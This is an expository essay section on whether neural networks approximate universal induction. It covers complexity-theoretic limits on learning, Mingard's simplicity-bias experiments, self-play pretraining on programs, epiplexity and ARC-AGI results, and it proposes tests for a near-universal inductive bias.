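Nearly all results showing that learning is infeasible depend on an unproven assumption. The Ingenia theorem assumes that even randomised programs can't solve all NP problems quickly. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems in NP have no fast solution. The theorem needs the stronger assumption because learning from random samples and Hirahara's reduction both involve chance.

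Hirahara's theorem limits the size of the learner's output program. For a learner that may output any efficient program, the known hardness results need stronger assumptions. Valiant's 1984 argument assumed that good ciphers exist. Later results, as Hirahara recounts, assume that particular NP problems are hard on average as well as in the worst case. Researchers would like to derive the same conclusion from the hardness of NP alone, but the standard kinds of proof can't achieve this unless much of what complexity theorists believe is wrong.

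| Result | Unproven assumption | Status of the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ingenia theorem, Hirahara's theorem | Randomised programs can't solve all NP problems quickly | Open |
| Learning is infeasible even if the learner may output any efficient program | Good ciphers exist, or particular NP problems are hard on average | Open |
| Rahul Ilango's results on finding small circuits | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Refuted in 2026 |
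| Putnam's argument, no-free-lunch theorems | None | Not applicable |

The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has at most three variables, grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation that month in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent in the running time grows more slowly than n. The refutation leaves P versus NP open because such a running time, 2^√n for example, can still exceed every fixed power of n when n is large.

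Lower bounds for learning that rely on the hypothesis are no longer supported. Ilango had used it to argue that it is hard to find the smallest circuit that agrees with a partly filled table of a function's values, a problem close to learning because the filled entries act as training examples. Hirahara has since proved that this problem is NP-hard without using the hypothesis, so there is still good reason to think it is hard. Ilango also used the hypothesis to argue that it is hard to find the smallest formula, a circuit that uses each intermediate result only once, when the table is complete. That argument no longer gives a reason to think this second problem is hard.

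The Ingenia theorem doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the claim about "astronomical" resources needs something like it. NP-hardness, together with the usual assumption, implies only that no polynomial limits the running time. A running time of n^(log log n), with logarithms to base 2, eventually exceeds every polynomial, but at n = 1,000 it is about nine billion steps, which a computer can perform in seconds. Showing that human-level situations require astronomical resources would take a numerical lower bound, which the theorem doesn't provide.

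Some results in this area are more encouraging. Hirahara and Nanashima construct a fast counterpart of Solomonoff's universal induction. It can extrapolate a sequence from any unknown randomised program that runs in t steps, using time polynomial in t. The construction works if a program can usually compute *time-bounded* Kolmogorov complexity quickly. This is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. Cryptographers expect this condition to be false, because it would make good ciphers impossible. But the result shows that the prospects for universal learning depend closely on which problems are hard on average.

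### Learnability and the axioms of set theory

The standard axioms of mathematics don't determine whether one kind of learning is possible. *Learnability Can Be Undecidable* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2019) considers an unknown distribution that gives positive probability to only finitely many points. The learner sees a random sample and has to output a finite set of points that contains nearly all the probability.

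If the points are whole numbers, this is easy. After 99 samples, the learner outputs every number from 0 up to the largest it has seen. The next number falls outside this set only if it is larger than all 99 samples, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 100.

The trick fails for real numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many of them lie below any positive one. Whether another method works depends on the *continuum hypothesis*, which states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. If the hypothesis is true, we can order the real numbers so that those before any given one can each be paired with a different whole number. The learner can then find the sampled number that comes last in this order, pair the numbers before it with whole numbers, and apply the original trick to those whole numbers. With 199 samples, it misses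 at most 1% of the probability on average. But if there are infinitely many sizes of infinity between the whole numbers and the real numbers, no learner succeeds. The standard axioms of mathematics allow either possibility.

This has little bearing on practical learners. The proof counts any mathematical function from samples to answers as a learner, even one that no program could compute, and no program could use the ordering of the real numbers. A computer also stores its data as finite strings of bits, which we can number, so the easy method for whole numbers applies. But the result does show that no counterpart of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension can settle learnability for every kind of learning problem.

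### Uncomputable, intractable or unlearnable?

People who argue that AI can't reach human level often disagree about where the obstacle lies. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts such arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, with human-level use of language as the test case:

| Kind of limit | The claim | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncomputability | No program could do it | Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems |
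| Intractability | A program could do it, but not in a feasible time | Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires solving the frame problem |
| Unlearnability | A fast program exists, but language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The Ingenia theorem |
| Representation | Language models can't express the right program | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" |
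| Category error | Using language isn't computation at all | The claim that training on text alone can't lead to learning meaning |

(The frame problem is roughly the problem of working out which of one's beliefs an event affects, without checking all of them.)

The classification separates proofs from conjectures. Fodor's argument is a conjecture, and Guerzhoy classes it as a claim that human-level language *may* be intractable, since people needn't solve the frame problem perfectly. Claiming that human-level language is definitely intractable would require a proof.

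The Ingenia theorem doesn't fit its row exactly. In Hirahara's hard cases, a number of examples proportional to the program's length is enough to determine whether a suitable program exists, but the learner doesn't have enough computing time to find the program. More computing power would help with that problem, but not with a shortage of data.

Guerzhoy also asks whether people who make such arguments are entitled to assume P ≠ NP. If physical processes on Earth produced people, and producing human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy finds P = NP easier to believe, and suggests that assuming P ≠ NP may beg the question. A simpler response is to deny that producing human-level language is intractable. P ≠ NP implies that some cases of a hard problem take a long time, and evolution's success is evidence that producing human-level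 language wasn't one of those cases. It is weaker evidence that human-level language can be learned from data, because evolution had billions of years and didn't work from samples of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments are about learnability, even when they seem to be about something else. For example, LeCun has argued that human-level language requires an internal model of the world and that language models lack one. But a large enough neural network could in principle represent such a model, so the argument depends on whether the network can learn one from text.

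Claims about what a system can learn are easier to test than to prove. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller noted that the language model GPT-2 couldn't complete the prompt "Three plus five equals", and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained only on text. Within months, GPT-3, a larger model of the same kind, could do simple arithmetic.

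## Do present AI systems behave like approximations of a universal learner?

A universal learner would favour functions with short descriptions before it saw any data, and with enough data it would adapt to any pattern a program can produce. Researchers have looked for both properties in neural networks. Ebtekar and colleagues think the evidence, which they call preliminary, suggests that leading AI systems roughly approximate universal induction. The most direct measurements come from networks small enough for researchers to determine which functions they compute before training.

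### The bias of an untrained network

A neural network's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine which function the network computes. If we set them at random, some functions come up far more often than others. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) treats these frequencies as the network's prior and measures them for yes-or-no functions of seven bits. Such a function gives a yes or no for each of the 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ of them, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to represent all of these functions.

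They drew 100 million random parameter settings and estimated the complexity K of the resulting functions. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so they used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated patterns. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. These effects nearly cancelled, so a random network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one. By contrast, a function picked uniformly from all 2¹²⁸ would almost certainly be complex.

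If the bias were slightly weaker, with probability falling only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with a complexity of 120 bits would together be about a thousand times as probable as those with a complexity of 20 bits. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the parameters from a wider distribution, with a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1. The simplest functions were still some 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the network usually computed a complex one because there are so many more of them.

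Next, they trained both networks to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased network did much better than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. In another experiment, they discarded every solution above a complexity limit. Raising the limit beyond the target's complexity steadily increased the random learner's errors but hardly affected the strongly biased network, whose prior served the same purpose as a small hypothesis class in classical theory.

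A calculation combining the prior with the training data also predicted the complexity of the functions the trained networks found. So in this system, most of the relevant bias was present before training. But this bias depends on how the parameters are set. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), includes a proof that the prior becomes uniform in the extreme case, which would make the network as unable to generalize as the Bayesian who gives every function the same probability.

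Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern with two standard image sets, handwritten digits and small photographs. Widening the distribution of the parameters made the networks generalise worse. However, these systems are too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues think that large language models also depend heavily on biases that arise during training.

The complexity measure is also limited, because it relies on a compressor that looks for repeated patterns. A short program can print a million binary digits of π, but such a compressor can hardly shorten them. The experiment therefore shows a bias towards one kind of simplicity, which may or may not extend to everything a short program can produce.

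Ebtekar and colleagues mention a possible cause of the bias. Gon Buzaglo and colleagues proved in 2024 that a disproportionate share of a wide network's parameter settings produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Narrow networks resemble small circuits, but a circuit has no loops or external memory, so it is not yet clear whether the same holds for short programs in general.

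A simplicity bias helps only if the data are simple in the same sense. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued in 2024 that real datasets share low-complexity structure with machine learning models, and that this is why one class of models can succeed in many fields. Ebtekar and colleagues don't disagree, but they ask what the complexity is measured relative to. They add that the meta-learning version of no free lunch rules out arguing from past success.

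### What it means that transformers can run any program

Several proofs show that transformers can in principle carry out any computation. A transformer that answers in a single pass performs a fixed number of steps, so it cannot carry out long computations. If it can write down intermediate results and read them back, as current reasoning models do, it can continue for as long as the problem requires. The proofs specify parameters that make the network reproduce the steps of a Turing machine. A recent paper, *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Qian Li and Yuyi Wang), shows that a network of fixed size is enough, given sufficient room for the intermediate results.

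These proofs concern what a network can represent. They don't show that training would find the right parameters, or that it favours short programs over the many longer ones that fit the same data. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same criticism of the older *universal approximation theorems*, which show that a large enough network can approximate practically any function as closely as one likes. Even histograms have this property, though people often cite the theorems to explain why neural networks work. A histogram with one bar for each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs can match any function of ten bits, but it is a lookup table and gives no information about inputs missing from its training data.

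The proofs remove one obstacle, since a network that couldn't represent loops couldn't favour short programs that use them, however it was trained. Experiments are still needed to find out whether a network learns such programs.

### Training on programs instead of natural data

Training a network on the outputs of random programs can bring it closer to universal induction. Solomonoff's prior is the distribution that random programs generate, so a network that predicts their outputs well must make predictions similar to those of the universal mixture. Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this in 2024, with a time limit on the programs. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) reports that their networks also did well on sequences from algorithmic processes outside the training data.

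Cowsik and colleagues replaced the random programs with ones that a second network chooses. Their *generator* writes programs in a minimal universal language with eight basic instructions, and their *learner* predicts the output one byte at a time. Both start with random parameters. The generator earns a reward when a sequence would push the learner's parameters along the same line as their recent changes. Rewarding it for outputs that are hard to predict would fail, because it could add random bytes. Patterns the learner has mastered produce almost no push, and noise should push in unrelated directions, so the highest rewards should go to programs just beyond what the learner can predict.

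Neither network trained on any natural data, yet the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, music, speech and computer code. For each kind of data, Cowsik and colleagues fitted the curve

loss = E + A × C^(−b),

where C is the amount of computation and E is a floor that the loss approaches. The exponent b determines how much of the gap between the current loss and the floor disappears when the computation increases tenfold. The exponents they report, along with published ones for networks that trained directly on each kind of data, translate into these percentages:

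| Data | Gap closed by self-play | Gap closed by training on that kind of data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web text | 25% | 10–20% |
| Small photographs | 28% | 14–21% |
| 8-bit audio | 45% | 24–28% |
| C code | 23% | 32% |
| Formal mathematics | 26% | 32% |

These figures measure how fast predictions improve, not how good they are. Prediction error has a higher floor under self-play, because no amount of computation will reveal the capital of France. Cowsik and colleagues separate such *contingent* information from *universal* structure, such as copying, repetition and nesting, which occurs in many kinds of data. They cautiously interpret the similar exponents as a sign that a good part of what networks gain from more natural data is universal structure.

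Networks trained on random programs from the same language improved much more slowly. These programs came from a fixed prior in Solomonoff's style, which gives every program some probability and favours short ones. A search through 164 million of them found arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7 but no Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones, all of which the generator had found by round 512. In theory, a universal prior only needs to give useful programs some weight, but a learner with a limited number of samples may never see them. Such a learner therefore needs a bias towards part of the program space.

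People supplied some of this bias, though far less than pretraining on the web provides. Cowsik and colleagues chose the reward after trying several at small scale, and they tuned four training settings using the learner's loss on web text and DNA.

They also trained networks on random grammars, whose nested structure resembles that of language. These networks did better than the self-play networks on text and code but worse on images, music, audio and speech. One would expect this if self-play gives a network a broader but less specialised bias.

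The learner could also work out new rules from examples in its input without any change to its parameters, which is called *in-context learning*. With enough examples, it reached almost 100% accuracy on reversing strings, simulating a stack and recalling paired items. It also learned to find the maximum, minimum or sum of numbers. On sums, it began by guessing the most common bytes. After a few examples, it copied earlier bytes instead, and became less confident when this failed. After about four examples it got the lower four bits of the sum right, and after eight it got the upper four right as well. A Bayesian mixture would behave in much the same way as its weight moved from one hypothesis to a better one. Networks trained on grammars or on the fixed prior couldn't learn all six tasks.

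Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the transformer's own inductive bias must contribute to this success, along with the synthetic data. By the no-free-lunch theorem, a network can fit all its training sequences and still do anything on new ones.

All these networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current language models. When Cowsik and colleagues trained one further on natural data, the benefit from self-play was useful but largely temporary. The network needed 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million, and 421 million tokens of image data instead of 588 million, but its advantage in loss had narrowed considerably by the end. For these kinds of data, then, ordinary training eventually teaches much of what self-play does.

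### What a learner with limited computation can extract

A universal learner with unlimited time could predict many sequences that look like noise to any network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of what a learner can extract within a time limit. Among the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within that limit, the best is the one with the smallest sum of program length and expected log loss on the data. Its length is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the learner can extract, and its expected loss is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random.

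Suppose a million bits of data come from a simple process that takes a long time to simulate, and that these are the best programs at three levels of computing time:

| Program | Time needed | Length in bits | Remaining loss in bits | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats every bit as a coin toss | Short | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |
| Knows many recurring shapes | Medium | 20,000 | 700,000 | 720,000 |
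| Simulates the process exactly | Long | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The epiplexity is 50 bits for a learner with little time, 20,000 for one with more time and 600 for one with enough time to run the simulation. A learner with moderate resources may therefore need to learn more than an ideal one, to make up for computation it can't perform.

Finzi and colleagues observed such differences with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's state from its own previous state and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules, so all of them have very short programs. Networks received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later:

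- Under rule 15, which produces regular patterns, they quickly learned to predict the result, and there was little structure to extract.
- Under rule 30, they made no progress at all.
- Under rule 54, they kept improving as they trained, and the measured epiplexity was high.

A universal learner would soon predict all three almost perfectly, since it could find the rule and run it. The networks behave like universal learners only when a pattern is both short to describe and feasible to extract. For example, if good ciphers exist, a short program can turn a secret key into a long sequence that no fast learner can distinguish from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that such sequences have almost no epiplexity.

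Another experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that could write out the intermediate rows. With little computation, direct prediction worked better, apparently because the networks learned how particular patterns travel and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, writing out the steps suddenly worked better, and epiplexity fell sharply. The short program had been available to the networks in principle, but training found it only with enough computation. The proofs about transformers leave open whether training will find such a program.

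Networks can also infer hidden causes. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and concealed h of the starting cells. The networks learned to make the best possible predictions, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. This is consistent with checking all 2^h possibilities and discarding those that don't fit, as a universal learner does. Levin search also takes exponential computation.

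One can estimate the epiplexity of real data by adding up how far a network's loss exceeds its final loss over the course of training. Finzi and colleagues estimate that web text has the most epiplexity, chess games have less, and small photographs have the least, with over 99% of their information looking random. The high epiplexity of text may help explain why pretraining on it transfers to so many other tasks. Cowsik and colleagues applied the same measure to their generator's programs and found that later ones contained more learnable structure than earlier ones.

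Finzi and colleagues emphasise that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure will be useful for a particular task. In one test, they trained networks on chess games with the final position written before the moves instead of after them. Games written in this order are harder to predict and have higher epiplexity. Networks trained this way were better at judging who was ahead in a position, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

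### The ARC-AGI record

The small networks in these experiments differ greatly from the systems people use. A prominent test of adaptation in leading AI systems is the ARC-AGI series of puzzles, which grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills. In ARC-AGI-2, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as requiring agents to adapt on the fly to unfamiliar interactive environments.

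| Test | System | Date | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's o3 | May 2025 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Leading models | March 2026 | under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% |
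| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% |

The early scores come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The November scores come from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) and gives the Claude score in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

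The setup, or *harness*, is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep notes of its choice, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the difference to the harness. OpenAI had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by changing two settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed old material to make room for new. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

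The higher scores are still meaningful, because a universal learner also bases each prediction on its whole history and would do badly if someone kept erasing part of it. The adapted setup is a reasonable test of what a model with a good memory can learn, though the standard setup is better for comparing models on equal terms.

An observation by ARC Prize, quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), also gives some evidence of how GPT-6 Astra solved the games. The system wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each environment, recording for instance which control moved which part. It did better than humans on 96% of the levels. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, calls the system impressive but thinks it is an open question how robust this ability is.

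Smaller teams have made similar progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's open competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% a year earlier. All the winning programs run offline.

These scores show that AI systems can work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples or by experiment, which they could barely do in early 2025. They don't show that the systems have anything like a universal bias, because the puzzles require only basic human knowledge, and a bias learned from human data should suit such puzzles well. Developers also knew the format and could train on similar puzzles. In terms of Baxter's theory of bias learning, the hidden puzzles may be new draws from a familiar distribution over tasks.

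### Is everything an approximation?

Sterkenburg doubts that calling an AI system an approximation of universal induction means anything. He argues that any computable predictor counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and limit on the calculation.

Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of a 1 from the proportion of 1s so far, is formally the first stage of an approximation to universal induction. To show this, we can design a universal machine on which the rule has the one-bit code 0 and the code for every other program starts with a 1. If we calculate this machine's universal mixture using only one-bit codes, the mixture contains only Laplace's rule. Raising the limit on code length brings in all the other programs. The same construction works for "always predict 1" and for any AI system people might build.

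Sterkenburg applies this to Mingard and colleagues' result, which he finds interesting and possibly significant. He objects, however, to treating a prior based on one compression method as a stand-in for *the* universal prior. He thinks it would be more useful to ask which kinds of data suit that prior's bias and which don't.

Ebtekar and colleagues let the learner's situation determine the reference machine. The machine has access to the information the learner already has, so nobody can choose it afterwards to make a particular system look good. They also suggest that a general AI system should aim for low regret against every method accessible to it, or at least those that need much less computation than the system has available. They would then use the ideal learner as a baseline for studying where real systems fall short.

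This gives "approximation" a meaning that Sterkenburg's construction doesn't trivialise, though it doesn't refute the construction. On 1,000 alternating bits, Laplace's rule has a loss of at least 1,000 bits. If a program for alternating bits takes 30 bits on an ordinary machine, it takes 31 on the contrived one, and the full mixture has a loss of at most about 31 bits on either. Judged by regret, Laplace's rule is therefore a very poor approximation whichever machine we use.

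However, Ebtekar and colleagues allow the learner's information to include the training data or the trained parameters, and therefore any bias a pretrained model picked up from the web. Such a model could fit the description either because its bias was nearly universal before training or merely because it learned a broad range of human subjects. They therefore call for measurements of how universal the bias of successful systems is before any training.

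### How to tell a near-universal bias from a broad learned one

A good test would fix the reference machine and the limit on computing time in advance, and use patterns that have short, fast programs but don't resemble natural data. It would give each pattern to an untrained network, which trains on the sequence as it arrives, and to a pretrained one. It would then measure each network's regret against the program that generated the pattern.

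If the bias is nearly universal, regret should depend mainly on the length of that program. For a 200-bit program, regret should be roughly 200 bits plus a constant, whether the output resembles a melody or is unlike anything ever recorded. With a broad learned bias, regret would be low for patterns similar to the training data and much higher for equally short programs of unfamiliar kinds. Gangloff and Hůla's puzzle networks behaved in this second way when they were given rules that linked columns after training only on rules that linked rows.

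Another test is to disguise familiar data, for example by replacing every byte of a text with a different byte according to a fixed table. An arbitrary table for 256 byte values takes about 1,684 bits to specify, so the disguise can raise a universal learner's total loss by only about that much plus a constant, however long the text is. A simple table, such as one that replaces each byte b with 255 − b, should raise it by only a few dozen bits. If a model lost even a tenth of a bit more per byte over a million bytes, its total loss would rise by 100,000 bits, which would be strong evidence that its predictions depend on how text normally looks.

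To test whether untrained networks favour short programs or only repeated patterns, researchers could compile tables that a standard compressor compresses to the same size, some of them random and the others produced by short, fast programs. If freshly initialised networks needed fewer examples to learn the program-generated tables, their bias would extend beyond the kind of simplicity that Mingard and colleagues measured. If they needed just as many, the bias would be useful but much narrower than Solomonoff's.

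The test has to use patterns that a learner with the same computing time could extract, and epiplexity is useful for identifying them. Failure on sequences from a good cipher would not count against a network, because no fast learner can predict them. Putnam's argument also shows that every network will fail on some computable sequences, so a test could at most show that a network's bias is nearly universal up to some program length and amount of computation.
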